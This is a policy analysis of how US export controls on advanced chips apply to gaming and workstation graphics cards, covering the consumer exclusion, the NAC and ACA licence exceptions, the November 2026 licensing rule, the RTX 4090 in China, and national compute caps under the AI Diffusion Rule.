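Nvidia's RTX Pro 4500 is a graphics card for workstations, the powerful desktop computers used by professionals such as engineers and film editors. It uses the same chip as the RTX 5080, with slightly fewer working units and twice the memory (32 GB). It scores well below 4,800, so its status depends only on the exclusion. BIS's guidance divides products by "datacenter or consumer use", and a card for film studios is for neither. Under the note itself, however, the card qualifies for the exclusion if Nvidia neither designed nor markets it for data centres.

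The larger RTX Pro 6000 exceeds 4,800 in every version, so none is exempt from 3A090. The server version needs a full licence. For the workstation versions, an exporter could argue that they are not for data centres and give notice instead. Two cards that perform the same calculations at the same speed could therefore be treated differently, mainly because one has fans.

### Refitted gaming cards

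Buyers can also turn a consumer card into something close to a server card after export. Workshops in China have moved the chips from RTX 4090s to new circuit boards with 48 GB of memory, double the original amount, and fitted slim "blower" coolers that push hot air out of the back of the computer. They have done the same with the RTX 4090 D, which scores 4,708 and qualified for the exclusion when Nvidia sold it in China.

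Tom's Hardware interprets the design test as covering such changes. On its reading, an RTX 4070 Ti only two slots thick, with a blower or without fans, would count as a data-centre board whatever its name. This is the journalist's example, not an official one, and it may go too far, since blower coolers also suit small desktop computers. But it shows that the board maker can matter as much as the chip maker. Nvidia supplies chips to several board makers, which choose their own coolers, so one could lose the exclusion for a product while the others kept it.

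If the conversion happens in China, the design test has little practical effect, because the exclusion is judged when the card is exported and a workshop can convert it afterwards with a few hours of soldering. BIS claims authority over transfers within a foreign country as well as over exports, so a workshop that sells converted cards to a data centre might need a licence in theory. That requirement would be hard to enforce against a small workshop in Shenzhen.

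### Desktop AI computers

The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells to AI software developers. It has 128 GB of memory shared between its processor and graphics units. Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second with sparsity. Halving that to remove sparsity and multiplying by four gives a TPP of 2,000. At that score, a chip stays outside both tiers of 3A090 only if its area exceeds 625 square millimetres, which is far larger than expected in a machine this size, so the DGX Spark needs the exclusion.

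Nvidia's small DGX machine probably qualifies because it is a desktop computer. However, it is built solely for AI, and its memory can hold models that would otherwise need several gaming cards. Nvidia also uses the DGX name for its data-centre systems and promotes the small machine for developing software that will later run on them. An official could treat that as marketing the machine for data centres, but it more naturally suggests that the customer will use a different machine there.

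AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a processor for laptops and small desktops, can also share up to 128 GB of memory with its graphics units. Its published speeds give a score of roughly 1,350, even with its separate AI unit included. That is below the 1,600 floor, so it needs no exclusion. Large memory makes both products useful for running big models, but neither the exclusion nor the thresholds take it into account.

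### Consoles and cloud gaming

Games consoles have now reached the thresholds too. Sony rates the PlayStation 5 Pro at 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,400 if the figure excludes sparsity. A chip with that TPP meets the definition of 3A090.a if its area is below 405 square millimetres, and recent console chips have been smaller than that. The exclusion clearly covers the PlayStation 5 Pro, since nobody designs or markets a console for data centres.

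A finished console may also fall outside the controls for a second reason. In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told a commenter that 4A090 covers only general-purpose computers. It gave DNA-sequencing machines as an example of equipment that is not covered, and told exporters to classify such equipment without regard to the chip inside. A console that runs only software approved by its maker has a good claim to the same treatment, although BIS did not mention consoles. This will matter if a future console exceeds 4,800, because the exclusion will no longer apply. The same treatment would not extend to the bare chips that AMD ships to console factories.

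Whether a console can run general-purpose software depends on its maker's choices. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3s, which could run such software until Sony removed the feature the same year.

Cloud gaming companies run games on their own servers and stream the picture to customers. The cards in those servers get no exclusion because they are designed for data centres, even if they only render games for consumers. A server card that renders games can therefore need a licence while a desktop machine built for AI doesn't. This is a strange result for a rule about AI, but it follows from a test based on place. BIS can defend it on the ground that the operator could switch the servers to AI work without moving them.

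### Nvidia's ban on data-centre use

Nvidia's own rule for separating the two markets is much older than the export controls. Morris (2018) reported in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* that the company had changed its terms for GeForce and Titan cards to prohibit their use in data centres, except for blockchain work such as mining cryptocurrency. The restriction is in the licence for the cards' driver software. Nvidia's stated reason was that it had not designed consumer cards for the heat and constant load of a data centre. It also had a commercial reason, since a top GeForce card cost upwards of $700 and the V100, its accelerator at the time, cost almost $10,000.

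The term is useful evidence that the product qualifies for the exclusion. A company that forbids data-centre use can plausibly argue that it doesn't market the product for data centres, and Nvidia's explanation about heat supports the claim that it didn't design the product for them either. Nvidia also had no export rule to evade in January 2018, nearly six years before the exclusion existed.

The term would work badly as a legal boundary. It binds the user of the software, so it does little against someone who writes or modifies a driver, as the Chinese team that trained Puro-2B did for speed. Cloud companies rent out RTX 5090s despite it. Only Nvidia can enforce it, and Nvidia has little reason to sue its customers. In 2018 Morris reported that an Nvidia spokesperson had offered to "work with" people whose use broke the terms, and had said most academic projects were too small to count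 as data centres. BIS might well decide that a university with 96 cards does count as one.

The blockchain exception in Nvidia's contract allows a warehouse of gaming cards to mine cryptocurrency, though such a warehouse is a data centre by any ordinary meaning. Nvidia was free to allow this, because a contract exists to protect the interests of the people who sign it. But if the exclusion depended on this contract, Nvidia could change the reach of American export law by editing its terms. BIS should treat the term as one piece of evidence of how the cards are marketed and give it little weight in judging what they are designed for.

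### Chips presumed to be for data centres

A chip factory cannot easily apply the consumer exclusion, because it receives a design file from a customer and may never see the product or its advertising. A customer who wanted a forbidden accelerator could describe it as a gaming chip.

Under rules the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2023, if a company based in an embargoed country ordered a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory had to treat the order as a warning sign that the chip might be controlled, and investigate. Gaming chips did not trigger this requirement, since even the largest use ordinary graphics memory. In January 2025 BIS went further, partly in answer to requests for clearer procedures, by presuming that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres.

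ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* stresses the importance of the second half of that presumption, because the licence requirement does not cover chips below the limit that are not for data centres. If a factory had to presume only that a chip was fast, the customer could still claim this exclusion.

For Nvidia and AMD the presumption is mostly paperwork, since a designer that BIS has approved or authorised can vouch for its chip's scores. A small company that wants to enter the gaming market has a harder time. It can avoid the presumption by keeping its chip under 30 billion transistors, but the RTX 5070, a mid-range card, already has about 31 billion. Otherwise, it can seek to become an approved designer. In April, BIS (2026) extended the application deadline to 31 December 2026, after which an applicant can count as "authorised" for only 180 days.

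The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed the ways of overcoming the presumption in November 2026 because it wanted more oversight of companies that use factories in third countries. The Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes a sharp cut in the fast route through approved packaging companies. The cut was meant to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies elsewhere, and the report expects it to affect Samsung's chip factories and Korean packagers.

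The rules therefore make opposite assumptions about a gaming chip before and after it is put on a card. At the factory, the chip in an RTX 5070 is presumed to be a data-centre chip until somebody proves otherwise. Once it is on a gaming card, the exporter can decide that it is not a data-centre product and ship it without seeking approval. The difference makes sense, because a finished card provides evidence that a design file does not. But the stricter presumption at the factory does not stop finished gaming cards from being used in servers.

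### Three other ways to draw the line

BIS could replace "designed or marketed" with a list of technical features, such as memory size and the speed of links to other chips. Companies would know which rules applied to their products, and a laboratory could check any product. But the L4, a data-centre card, has less memory than an RTX 5090 and no NVLink, so a test based on those two features could not cover the L4 without also covering the RTX 5090. Adding "no fans" to the list would cover the L4, but a workshop can change a cooler in minutes. BIS would also need to raise any memory limit regularly as games and home computers use more memory.

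The sales channel is another possible test. Products that shops sell singly to the public would count as consumer products, and those that manufacturers sell in bulk to companies would not. Customs officers and distributors could apply this test without knowing anything about chips. But online shops sell the workstation version of the RTX Pro 6000 singly to anyone, so it would count as a consumer card even though it matches Nvidia's server card in speed and memory. The test would also encourage data-centre buyers to buy from shops, as some already do.

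An end-use test would depend on what the buyer will do with the product rather than on the product itself. This comes closest to what officials care about, and BIS already uses it elsewhere. Its new control on remote access depends on whether a data centre serves companies from embargoed countries, applies to later changes of use, and exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users of shops and social media. Under a pure end-use test, however, an H100 bought for weather forecasting would escape the AI controls, even though its owner could start training a language model on it the next day. The test also requires somebody to know how the product is used, which is realistic for a few thousand data-centre operators but not for millions of people buying graphics cards.

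Technical features are the best of the three replacements for "designed", because outsiders can verify them and they give some indication of what a card can do. The marketing test would still be needed, because a company that builds servers from RTX 5080s changes none of the cards' features, and its advertising may be the only sign of what it is selling.

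## What requiring a licence for consumer cards would involve

US law already controls exports of the fastest consumer cards. Suppose an American distributor wants to sell 200 RTX 5090s to a computer shop in Singapore.

### One shipment, step by step

The distributor first classifies the card. The RTX 5090 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,704, above the consumer exclusion's limit of 4,800, so its chip falls under 3A090.a and the finished card under the matching entry, 4A090. An RTX 5080 would need little further checking because the exclusion keeps it out of both entries, though a few heavily sanctioned countries would still be off limits.

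The distributor next has to check the destination and the buyer. Singapore has been on the list of countries to which exports need a licence since 19 November 2026. The distributor must also find out who owns the shop. Since November 2023, a chip in 3A090.a has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another embargoed country, wherever the buyer is. Exporters began to ask whether this requirement still applied after the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved it to a different part of the regulations. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did.

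The distributor also checks the shop's name against the government's lists of restricted buyers. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions on listed companies to businesses in which they own half or more, then suspended the change two months later. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. If BIS lets the suspension lapse, the distributor will also need the shop's ownership records, because a shop that isn't on the lists could still be restricted through its owners.

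If an export requires a licence, the distributor checks whether an exception applies. Only some of the usual exceptions are available for advanced chips, and the two that matter for gaming cards are Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).

If no licence exception covers a sale, the distributor applies for a licence online, giving the product, quantity, value and parties. BIS estimates that the application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. That is plausible for the form itself, but tracing a foreign shop's owners could take days.

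BIS then consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments. Under a 1995 executive order, they have 30 days to make a recommendation, and the government should decide within 90 days or refer the case to the President. Time spent waiting for more information from the applicant does not count towards these limits. An approval usually comes with conditions, such as a ban on resale to certain buyers. The distributor enters the licence number in the electronic export declaration and keeps its records for five years. If the shop later wants to send the cards to China, it needs separate permission.

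A direct sale to China would face further obstacles. The January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review for chips with the RTX 5090's specifications, but only under conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote with accelerators in mind. According to BIS, the exporter must certify that there is enough supply in the United States and that production for China won't take factory capacity from American customers. That would be hard to certify for a card that American shops were rationing in October. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the policy came out, so the next gaming flagship would not qualify. The recipient must also screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026), which makes little sense for a games shop, though it does for a cloud company.

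### The notified exception and its 2024 split

BIS created the NAC licence exception in October 2023. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are eligible for it because they are not data-centre products, and the exception sets no upper limit on their speed.

In April 2024 BIS gave a separate name, ACA, to the NAC exports that required no notice, as the US Census Bureau's *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* explained to exporters. NAC now covers exports to China, Macau and other embargoed countries, and to companies based in them. ACA covers exports to other countries that BIS watches for national-security or missile-related reasons, such as Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia.

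The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the procedure. The exporter submits the card's scores and a data sheet at least 25 calendar days before shipping under NAC, through the online system used for licence applications. Export Compliance Daily's *Census Issues AES Codes for Exports Under BIS License Exception NAC* (2024) adds that the bureau receives the names of the parties and the shipment's volume and value. On the twenty-fifth day, the tracking system issues either a confirmation number, which goes on the export declaration, or an instruction to apply for a licence.

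The fixed deadline is the main advantage over an ordinary application, but three events pause the countdown: a lapse in government funding, a catastrophe such as extreme weather, and a computer failure lasting several days. The federal shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the review period.

One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same end user, up to a stated quantity and value. The exporter may base those figures on expected sales, but needs a written purchase order for each shipment. This works well for a company equipping an office or studio, but badly for shops, because their customers are unknown when the cards leave the United States and BIS does not accept a distributor as the end user. Gaming cards sold in the usual way therefore do not qualify for NAC, even if the cards themselves can.

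Neither exception overrides the separate sanctions on countries such as Russia and Iran, or the restrictions on listed companies and military users. In practice, NAC matters for gaming cards mainly because of China.

### The law in December 2026

The table shows what an exporter needs for an RTX 5090, assuming the buyer is not on a restricted list. The entries for NAC and ACA follow the November 2024 wording.

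| Buyer | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A shop in Germany or Japan with no parent in an embargoed country | No licence |
| A shop in Kazakhstan or Saudi Arabia with no such parent | ACA: a purchase order but no notice |
| A company in China, or one elsewhere with a Chinese parent | NAC: a notice and 25 days' wait, otherwise a licence |
| A US-headquartered company in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | No licence, but the exporter must report |
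| Any other shop in those five countries | A licence, unless ACA now covers them |

The last row matters most for ordinary gamers. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced semiconductors, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines by a control-list entry that includes the RTX 5090. The only exclusion in BIS's summary of the five-country requirement is for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent. A card with a total processing performance above 4,800 is therefore covered by default, and whether it needs an individual licence depends on licence exception ACA.

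On the 2024 wording, ACA would not cover exports to the five countries, because none of them is in either of the two country groups it applies to. A distributor could then send 200 RTX 5090s to Riyadh without telling BIS but would need a licence to send them to Singapore. That would be odd for gaming cards, though BIS chose the five because it thought chips were more likely than usual to be diverted from them. The November rule also amended the part of the regulations that contains ACA, so an exporter needs to check ACA's current country list before relying on it.

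The rescission also removed several exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule had created, according to Morrison Foerster. One was the small-order exception, and without it even a few cards can need a licence. NAC and ACA are older than the rule, so they did not depend on it. The licence requirement also covers transfers within the five countries. A change of end user normally counts as a transfer, so a shop's licence would also have to allow sales to its customers.

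The exclusion for American companies is more useful to cloud providers than to card sellers. Amazon can use it to equip a data centre in Singapore, but few computer shops in Jakarta or São Paulo have an American parent company.

BIS released the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, which gave exporters little time to prepare. Goods already on the way had a conditional 30-day allowance. A separate 90-day period applies to data centres that were already serving companies from embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly described it as time for companies with pending sales to get licences.

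In the first reported response, Dell, Supermicro and other server makers were told to suspend deliveries to the four South-East Asian countries, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (TechSpot, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. Both reports concern servers, but a distributor with a few hundred gaming cards has the same reason to wait and much less money for lawyers.

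### Bills that would reach gaming cards

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. The Act would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. It defines the products by their control-list entries, including 3A090 and 4A090, so it would cover the RTX 4090 and 5090 but not the RTX 5080. Any later change BIS made to the entries would also apply, so deleting the consumer exclusion would extend the location requirement to mid-range cards without another vote in Congress.

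The GAIN AI Act would instead have given American buyers priority over buyers in countries of concern. An early version counted chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more as advanced. Without an exclusion for consumer cards, that would include the RTX 5070 Ti, which has a TPP of 2,812. The Senate put the proposal in its defence bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final act that December.

Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

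### The RTX 4090 in China

The only real trial of these controls on a mass-market gaming card began on 17 October 2023, and people disagreed at once about what the new rule meant. Nvidia told investors that day that the new requirements covered the RTX 4090. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, could easily lead a reader to conclude that the card could be exported freely, because it mentions the exemption for consumer chips and describes the notification as a requirement for chips "just below the restricted threshold".

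Nvidia was right that the card was controlled, but the rule did not ban it. An exporter could have used the NAC licence exception to send RTX 4090s to China. Nvidia instead withdrew the card from normal sale there and designed a slower one. Part of the reason is probably that the exception requires a known end user, and Nvidia sells gaming cards through board makers and shops.

Chinese buyers rushed to get the remaining cards. The RTX 4090 had launched in China at 12,999 yuan, but by late October sellers were asking 20,000 yuan or more, and some asked far more. Prices also rose in the United States, from the official $1,599 to above $2,000 by the end of the year. Both the controls and growing demand for AI hardware everywhere contributed to the increases.

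Nvidia announced the RTX 4090 D at the end of December 2023, at the RTX 4090's official price. It followed with two reduced versions of the RTX 5090, the 5090 D in January 2025 and the 5090 D V2 that August.

| Card | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,708 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
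| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

The 5090 D's score is calculated from its advertised 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which assume sparsity.

The control had little effect on Chinese AI users in the case of the RTX 4090 D, since they needed only 12 percent more of these cards than RTX 4090s to get the same total TPP. The RTX 5090 D's TPP was cut more, so matching the RTX 5090 would take 41 percent more cards. But Nvidia left its memory unchanged, so it could generate text for a single user about as fast as the RTX 5090. Only the RTX 5090 D V2 affected that work, because Nvidia cut both its memory and its bandwidth by a quarter. A 4-bit copy of Qwen3-235B, the large Alibaba model, fits on five RTX 5090s or six V2s. BIS's use of bandwidth as a criterion for the H20 in April 2025 may explain these cuts, which the 4,800 TPP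 limit cannot.

Full-speed cards evidently still reached China. The RTX 5090 went on sale more than a year after the control began, so every one in the country arrived while it was in force, and Luo, Cui and colleagues used 96 of them to train Puro-2B. Some may have come in under notices or licences, but many others were more likely smuggled, because the cards are small, valuable and sold in shops around the world. The RTX 4090s in Chinese laboratories are weaker evidence that cards got past the control, since buyers had a year to import them legally before it began.

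The control ended the official supply of RTX 4090s to China and made unofficial supply expensive. It did not prevent laboratories from building small clusters, and a close substitute remained on open sale. Nobody has shown that a Chinese military project failed or slowed down for lack of RTX 4090s, although outsiders would be unlikely to see such evidence.

Many board makers assembled their cards in China, so the licence requirement meant they needed permission to bring in the controlled chips or had to move the work. PC Partner, the Hong Kong company behind Zotac graphics cards, moved its headquarters to Singapore and opened a factory in Indonesia. Both countries are now on the November 2026 list. The exception for chip manufacturing that BIS kept may protect such factories, but companies that moved to avoid the earlier licence requirement now have to check whether the new one applies to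 them.

### How many applications

Manufacturers shipped roughly 40 million desktop graphics cards a year in the mid-2020s. About a dozen large board makers supply most of them, through perhaps a few hundred national distributors and many thousands of shops. BIS had about 600 staff for all its work and received around 40,000 licence applications a year, each of which typically took more than a month to process. In 2025, a backlog delayed thousands of applications for months.

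The number of new applications would depend more on who had to apply than on the number of cards. The table assumes that three-quarters of all cards go to buyers outside the United States. Of those cards, it assumes that 2 percent exceed 4,800, a third are at least as fast as an RTX 5070, and a twentieth go to the five countries. All four figures are guesses, but the columns differ so much that more accurate figures would not change the conclusion.

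| Cards that need a licence | Cards a year | One application per 500 cards | One per 50 cards | One per card |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above 4,800, five countries only | 30,000 | 60 | 600 | 30,000 |
| Above 4,800, all countries | 600,000 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 600,000 |
| RTX 5070 and faster, all countries | 10 million | 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 million |

Licensing flagship cards by distributor would be easy, adding only 3 percent to the licence applications BIS receives each year, even if the rule applied worldwide. Requiring a licence for each shop order would add 30 percent, a serious burden for an agency that recently had a backlog. Requiring one for every buyer would multiply the total by 16. At BIS's estimate of 29.7 minutes per form, buyers would spend 297,000 hours a year on the forms, equivalent to about 150 full-time jobs, not counting the time officials would need to review them.

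After approving a sale, BIS would also have to check how the cards are used. It carries out somewhat more than a thousand such checks a year on foreign buyers of all kinds of American goods. It could visit a distributor's warehouse, but not the homes of 500 people who each bought a card. Small cards are easy to pass on, and a buyer who promises not to resell one can break the promise years later.

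### What prior permission can achieve

The best argument for licensing is that it identifies buyers before the cards leave the country. A notice or an application gives BIS names, quantities and values that it can compare with intelligence reports and other applications. An order for 2,000 RTX 5090s from a new company with no shops would stand out. Once the cards have left, BIS has to find them, and by then a workshop may have fitted them with new memory and coolers.

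Licensing also suits large orders, because it would be difficult to buy the roughly 67,000 RTX 5090s needed for a frontier training run through honest shops without a distributor noticing. If BIS's aim is to prevent very large clusters of gaming cards, licensing at distributor level would probably be enough, and the market seems unlikely to produce them anyway.

Small clusters are much harder to stop. A university or an army unit that wants 96 cards can buy them from dozens of shops in countries where it needs no licence. A distributor's application would show BIS only that the distributor wanted cards to sell. To learn who used the cards, BIS would need applications from final buyers, and the table shows that these would be too numerous for any agency to handle. Even then, a buyer with something to hide would use a front company or a friend.

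Buyers can also smuggle cards out of the United States, where a sale to a local customer needs no export licence. In October 2026 the American retailer Micro Center began asking RTX 5090 buyers to show identification, declare that the product is for their own use or name the person who will use it, and promise that it will never leave the country. TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form* (2026) cites a customer who said they had to let the shop scan their driving licence to buy a complete computer. Two people said the shop had refused to sell them a card because they had bought one before.

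Federal law doesn't seem to require this form, although it follows the government's advice on preventing diversion, according to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026). The form would make a false statement easier to prove and might put off a casual reseller, but it can't bind someone who buys the card second-hand, as TechSpot points out. The shop also keeps a copy of the customer's identity document, even if the customer wants the card for games, and controls on individual buyers might feel similar.

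### The costs, and who might gain

The main problem for a shop abroad would be delay. A 25-day wait would matter little over the two years a card sells, but it would matter more at launch, when demand is highest. A distributor that must wait for approval either orders late or ties up money in stock it cannot ship. Large distributors could spread the cost of a compliance department over many orders, but small ones might stop selling flagship cards, which would leave buyers in poorer countries with fewer sellers and higher prices.

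The present price of the RTX 5090 is poor evidence of this effect. TechSpot reported that buyers usually had to pay more than $7,000 for the card in October 2026, three and a half times the launch price, and that one special edition cost $11,229. Those are prices in the United States, where no licence is needed, so the memory shortage and demand from AI users are more likely causes. Export limits might lower American prices a little by keeping more cards in the country, although the rush of late 2023 raised them at first.

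Licensing could also help foreign rivals, though there are few. Three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, make almost all the graphics chips that gamers buy, and the other makers are Chinese. Moore Threads began selling its MTT S80 gaming card in 2022. The card had 16 GB of memory but performed poorly in many games, partly because its driver software was immature. In 2025 another company, Lisuan, presented a card with 12 GB of memory, and its demonstrations suggested speeds close to those of Nvidia's RTX 4060. That December, Moore Threads announced a new gaming design and promised about fifteen times the S80's performance in games.

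Even if Lisuan's card matches Nvidia's RTX 4060 in everyday use, the RTX 4060 is a modest standard, with a TPP of about 970, one-seventh of the RTX 5090's. A gamer in São Paulo who can't get an RTX 5090 is much more likely to buy an RTX 5080, which needs no licence, than a Chinese card, so American companies would keep most of those sales.

The risk would be greater if BIS also required licences for mid-range cards. Every 70-class card would then be harder to get, and the best Nvidia card available without a licence would be something like the RTX 5060 Ti. Chinese makers could plausibly reach that level within a generation or two. They would also have a large home market in which to improve their drivers, the part of the product that most needs a large user base to improve. The Chinese government can encourage this whatever the US does, but a licence requirement for ordinary gaming cards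 would give shops outside China a reason to stock Chinese ones.

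## What counting consumer cards against a national cap would do

A licence requirement for the RTX 5090 affects people who want that card. If the card also counted against a national cap, each one sold to a gamer would leave less of the cap for the country's universities and data centres. No such cap has ever operated, so any account of its effects has to rely on the text of the AI Diffusion Rule and on arithmetic.

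### The allowances in the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule gave every Tier 2 country the same allowance, 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulations, shows that a government could as much as double its country's cap by giving Washington assurances. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence research institute, predicted that the increase would depend on how closely the country agreed to follow American security and export policies. The allowance did not renew each year, so a country that used it all in 2025 could get no more until after 2027, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from a Washington think tank.

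Only chips shipped under an individual licence used up the cap. Buyers had several other ways to get chips:

| Route | Limit | Counted against the national cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | 790 million TPP per country, or up to 1,580 million by agreement | Yes |
| Small-order allowance | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | No |
| National validated end user | Per company and country: 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | No |
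| Universal validated end user (Tier 1 companies only) | 7 percent of the company's computing power in any one Tier 2 country, 25 percent in all of them | No |
| Manufacturing exception | None | No |
| Licence exception ACA, for products not meant for data centres | None | No |

By 2027, one company that had passed the security review could have held 6.4 times as much computing power in a country as the cap allowed for all unvetted buyers there combined. The small-order allowance covered about 1,700 H100s, or 4,000 RTX 5090s. A parent company and its subsidiaries shared one allowance, and the chips had to go directly to the customer.

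When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved an export, it counted the chips' computing power toward the cap, whether or not they ever arrived. The BIS press release described the total as chips "exported or reexported", but the regulations count the total processing performance (TPP) "licensed" since the start of 2025, and BIS guidance uses the same measure. The regulations also call the cap an "installed base", which is misleading because chips exported before 2025 did not count.

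### Whether gaming cards counted

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day of its release. In a statement that The FPS Review reprinted, the company said the rule would control "technology that is already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs" and weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, wrote the statement and also complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret, according to TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*. A source at Nvidia later said the rule would capture many of the GPUs used in gaming, as Combs reported in *US chip export 'AI diffusion' rules are under the microscope*. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, told BIS that the quotas covered "both data center and consumer products".

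According to The Edge Singapore, however, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that gaming chips were excluded. Notebookcheck also reported an exception for them, and IDSA wrote that retail purchases, mainly for gaming, did not count towards the national allocation.

The rule's consumer exclusion exempted the RTX 5080. The RTX 5090 was covered because the rule required a licence to export any 3A090.a chip to any country. But the rule also extended licence exception ACA to every country outside Tier 3, for any product not designed or marketed for data centres. Exporters could therefore send RTX 5090s to India or Brazil without a licence, and those cards did not count toward either country's total.

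Raimondo and IDSA were right about the result. Nvidia was right that the rule formally extended controls on its fastest gaming cards to the whole world, though few people would call a computer with an RTX 5090 "mainstream". The Nvidia source may have been thinking of the server cards that cloud gaming companies use, some of which did count against the caps. The Semiconductor Industry Association was wrong about quotas on finished gaming cards.

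IDSA's word "retail" is also slightly inaccurate, because the exception depended on the product, not how it was sold. A single H100 bought from a shop would have needed a licence or another exception, while five thousand RTX 5090s sold to one Indian data centre could, on the wording of ACA, have gone uncounted against the national cap. BIS had evidently considered clusters of gaming cards, because the same rule required exporters using the notified exception, which covers China, to disclose whether the cards were for a cluster and how powerful it would be. It did not require this of exporters using ACA.

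If caps returned in the same form, BIS could count flagship gaming cards by withdrawing ACA from Tier 2 countries. To count cheaper ones, it would also have to narrow or delete the consumer exclusion.

### What 790 million TPP buys

The table shows how many of each chip a country could buy under the cap, which is the cap divided by the chip's score. The last column compares those chips' total 16-bit training speed with that of the H100s the country could buy instead.

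| Chip | TPP | Number under the cap | Combined training speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 100% |
| B300 | 56,000 | 14,100 | 64% |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 117,800 | 50% |
| RTX 5080 | 3,602 | 219,300 | 50% |
| RTX 5070 | 1,976 | 399,800 | 50% |

Gaming cards do badly because TPP ignores the limit that Nvidia puts on their training speed.

The cap would allow 49,900 H100s or 158,000 of the much slower A100s, but published estimates differ. IDSA cites one estimate of about 50,000 H100s and another of about 50,000 A100s, then proposes its own figure of 24,950 H100s. That figure assumes BIS wanted the highest speed a manufacturer advertises, including sparsity, but the definition of TPP excludes sparsity.

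### How much gamers would use

Sales figures for graphics cards in individual Tier 2 countries are hard to find, so the estimates here rest on assumptions. Manufacturers shipped 44.28 million desktop cards worldwide in 2025, according to Jon Peddie Research, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market*. Shenoy and Singh (2026) of the research company IDC reported that Indians bought 7.3 million consumer PCs that year. If they bought one desktop card for every seven of those PCs, they bought about a million cards, or 2.3 percent of the world total. The figure for Brazil, half of India's, is a guess.

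The shares are the same ones used earlier for licence applications. Two percent of cards score above 4,800, and a third are at least as fast as an RTX 5070. Cards at least that fast that score no more than 4,800 are assumed to average 2,500.

| | India | Brazil |
|---|---:|---:|
| Desktop cards sold a year | 1 million | 500,000 |
| **Counting cards above 4,800** | | |
| Cards counted a year | 20,000 | 10,000 |
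| TPP a year | 134 million | 67 million |
| Share of the cap used in three years | 51% | 25% |
| **Counting the RTX 5070 and faster** | | |
| Cards counted a year | 330,000 | 165,000 |
| TPP a year | 909 million | 455 million |
| Time until the cap runs out | 10 months | 21 months |

The result for flagships depends heavily on the 2 percent assumption, which may be too high for India, especially now that an RTX 5090 costs more than $7,000 in the United States. If it were half a percent, Indian gamers would use 13 percent of the cap in three years.

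The result for the lower line is more robust. If India bought half as many cards as the table assumes, its cap would still run out in less than two years. TweakTown's *NVIDIA and GeForce RTX has 94% of the discrete GPU market* reports that Jon Peddie Research expected sales to fall by almost 10 percent in 2026, which would delay the date the cap runs out by about a month. The share of faster cards could also be higher. DLCompare's *Retailer report* gives one shop's sales for a week in August 2025, when three models between the two lines (the RX 9070 XT, RTX 5070 Ti and RTX 5080) made up 52 percent of the 2,535 cards sold. That shop probably attracts keen gamers, so its mix is a poor guide to a whole country's.

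According to IDSA, the Indian government wanted a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, which would use 20 percent of the cap if they were H100s. The cap has room for those and the flagship gaming cards. Under the lower threshold, however, gamers could use up the whole cap before the government finished its tender.

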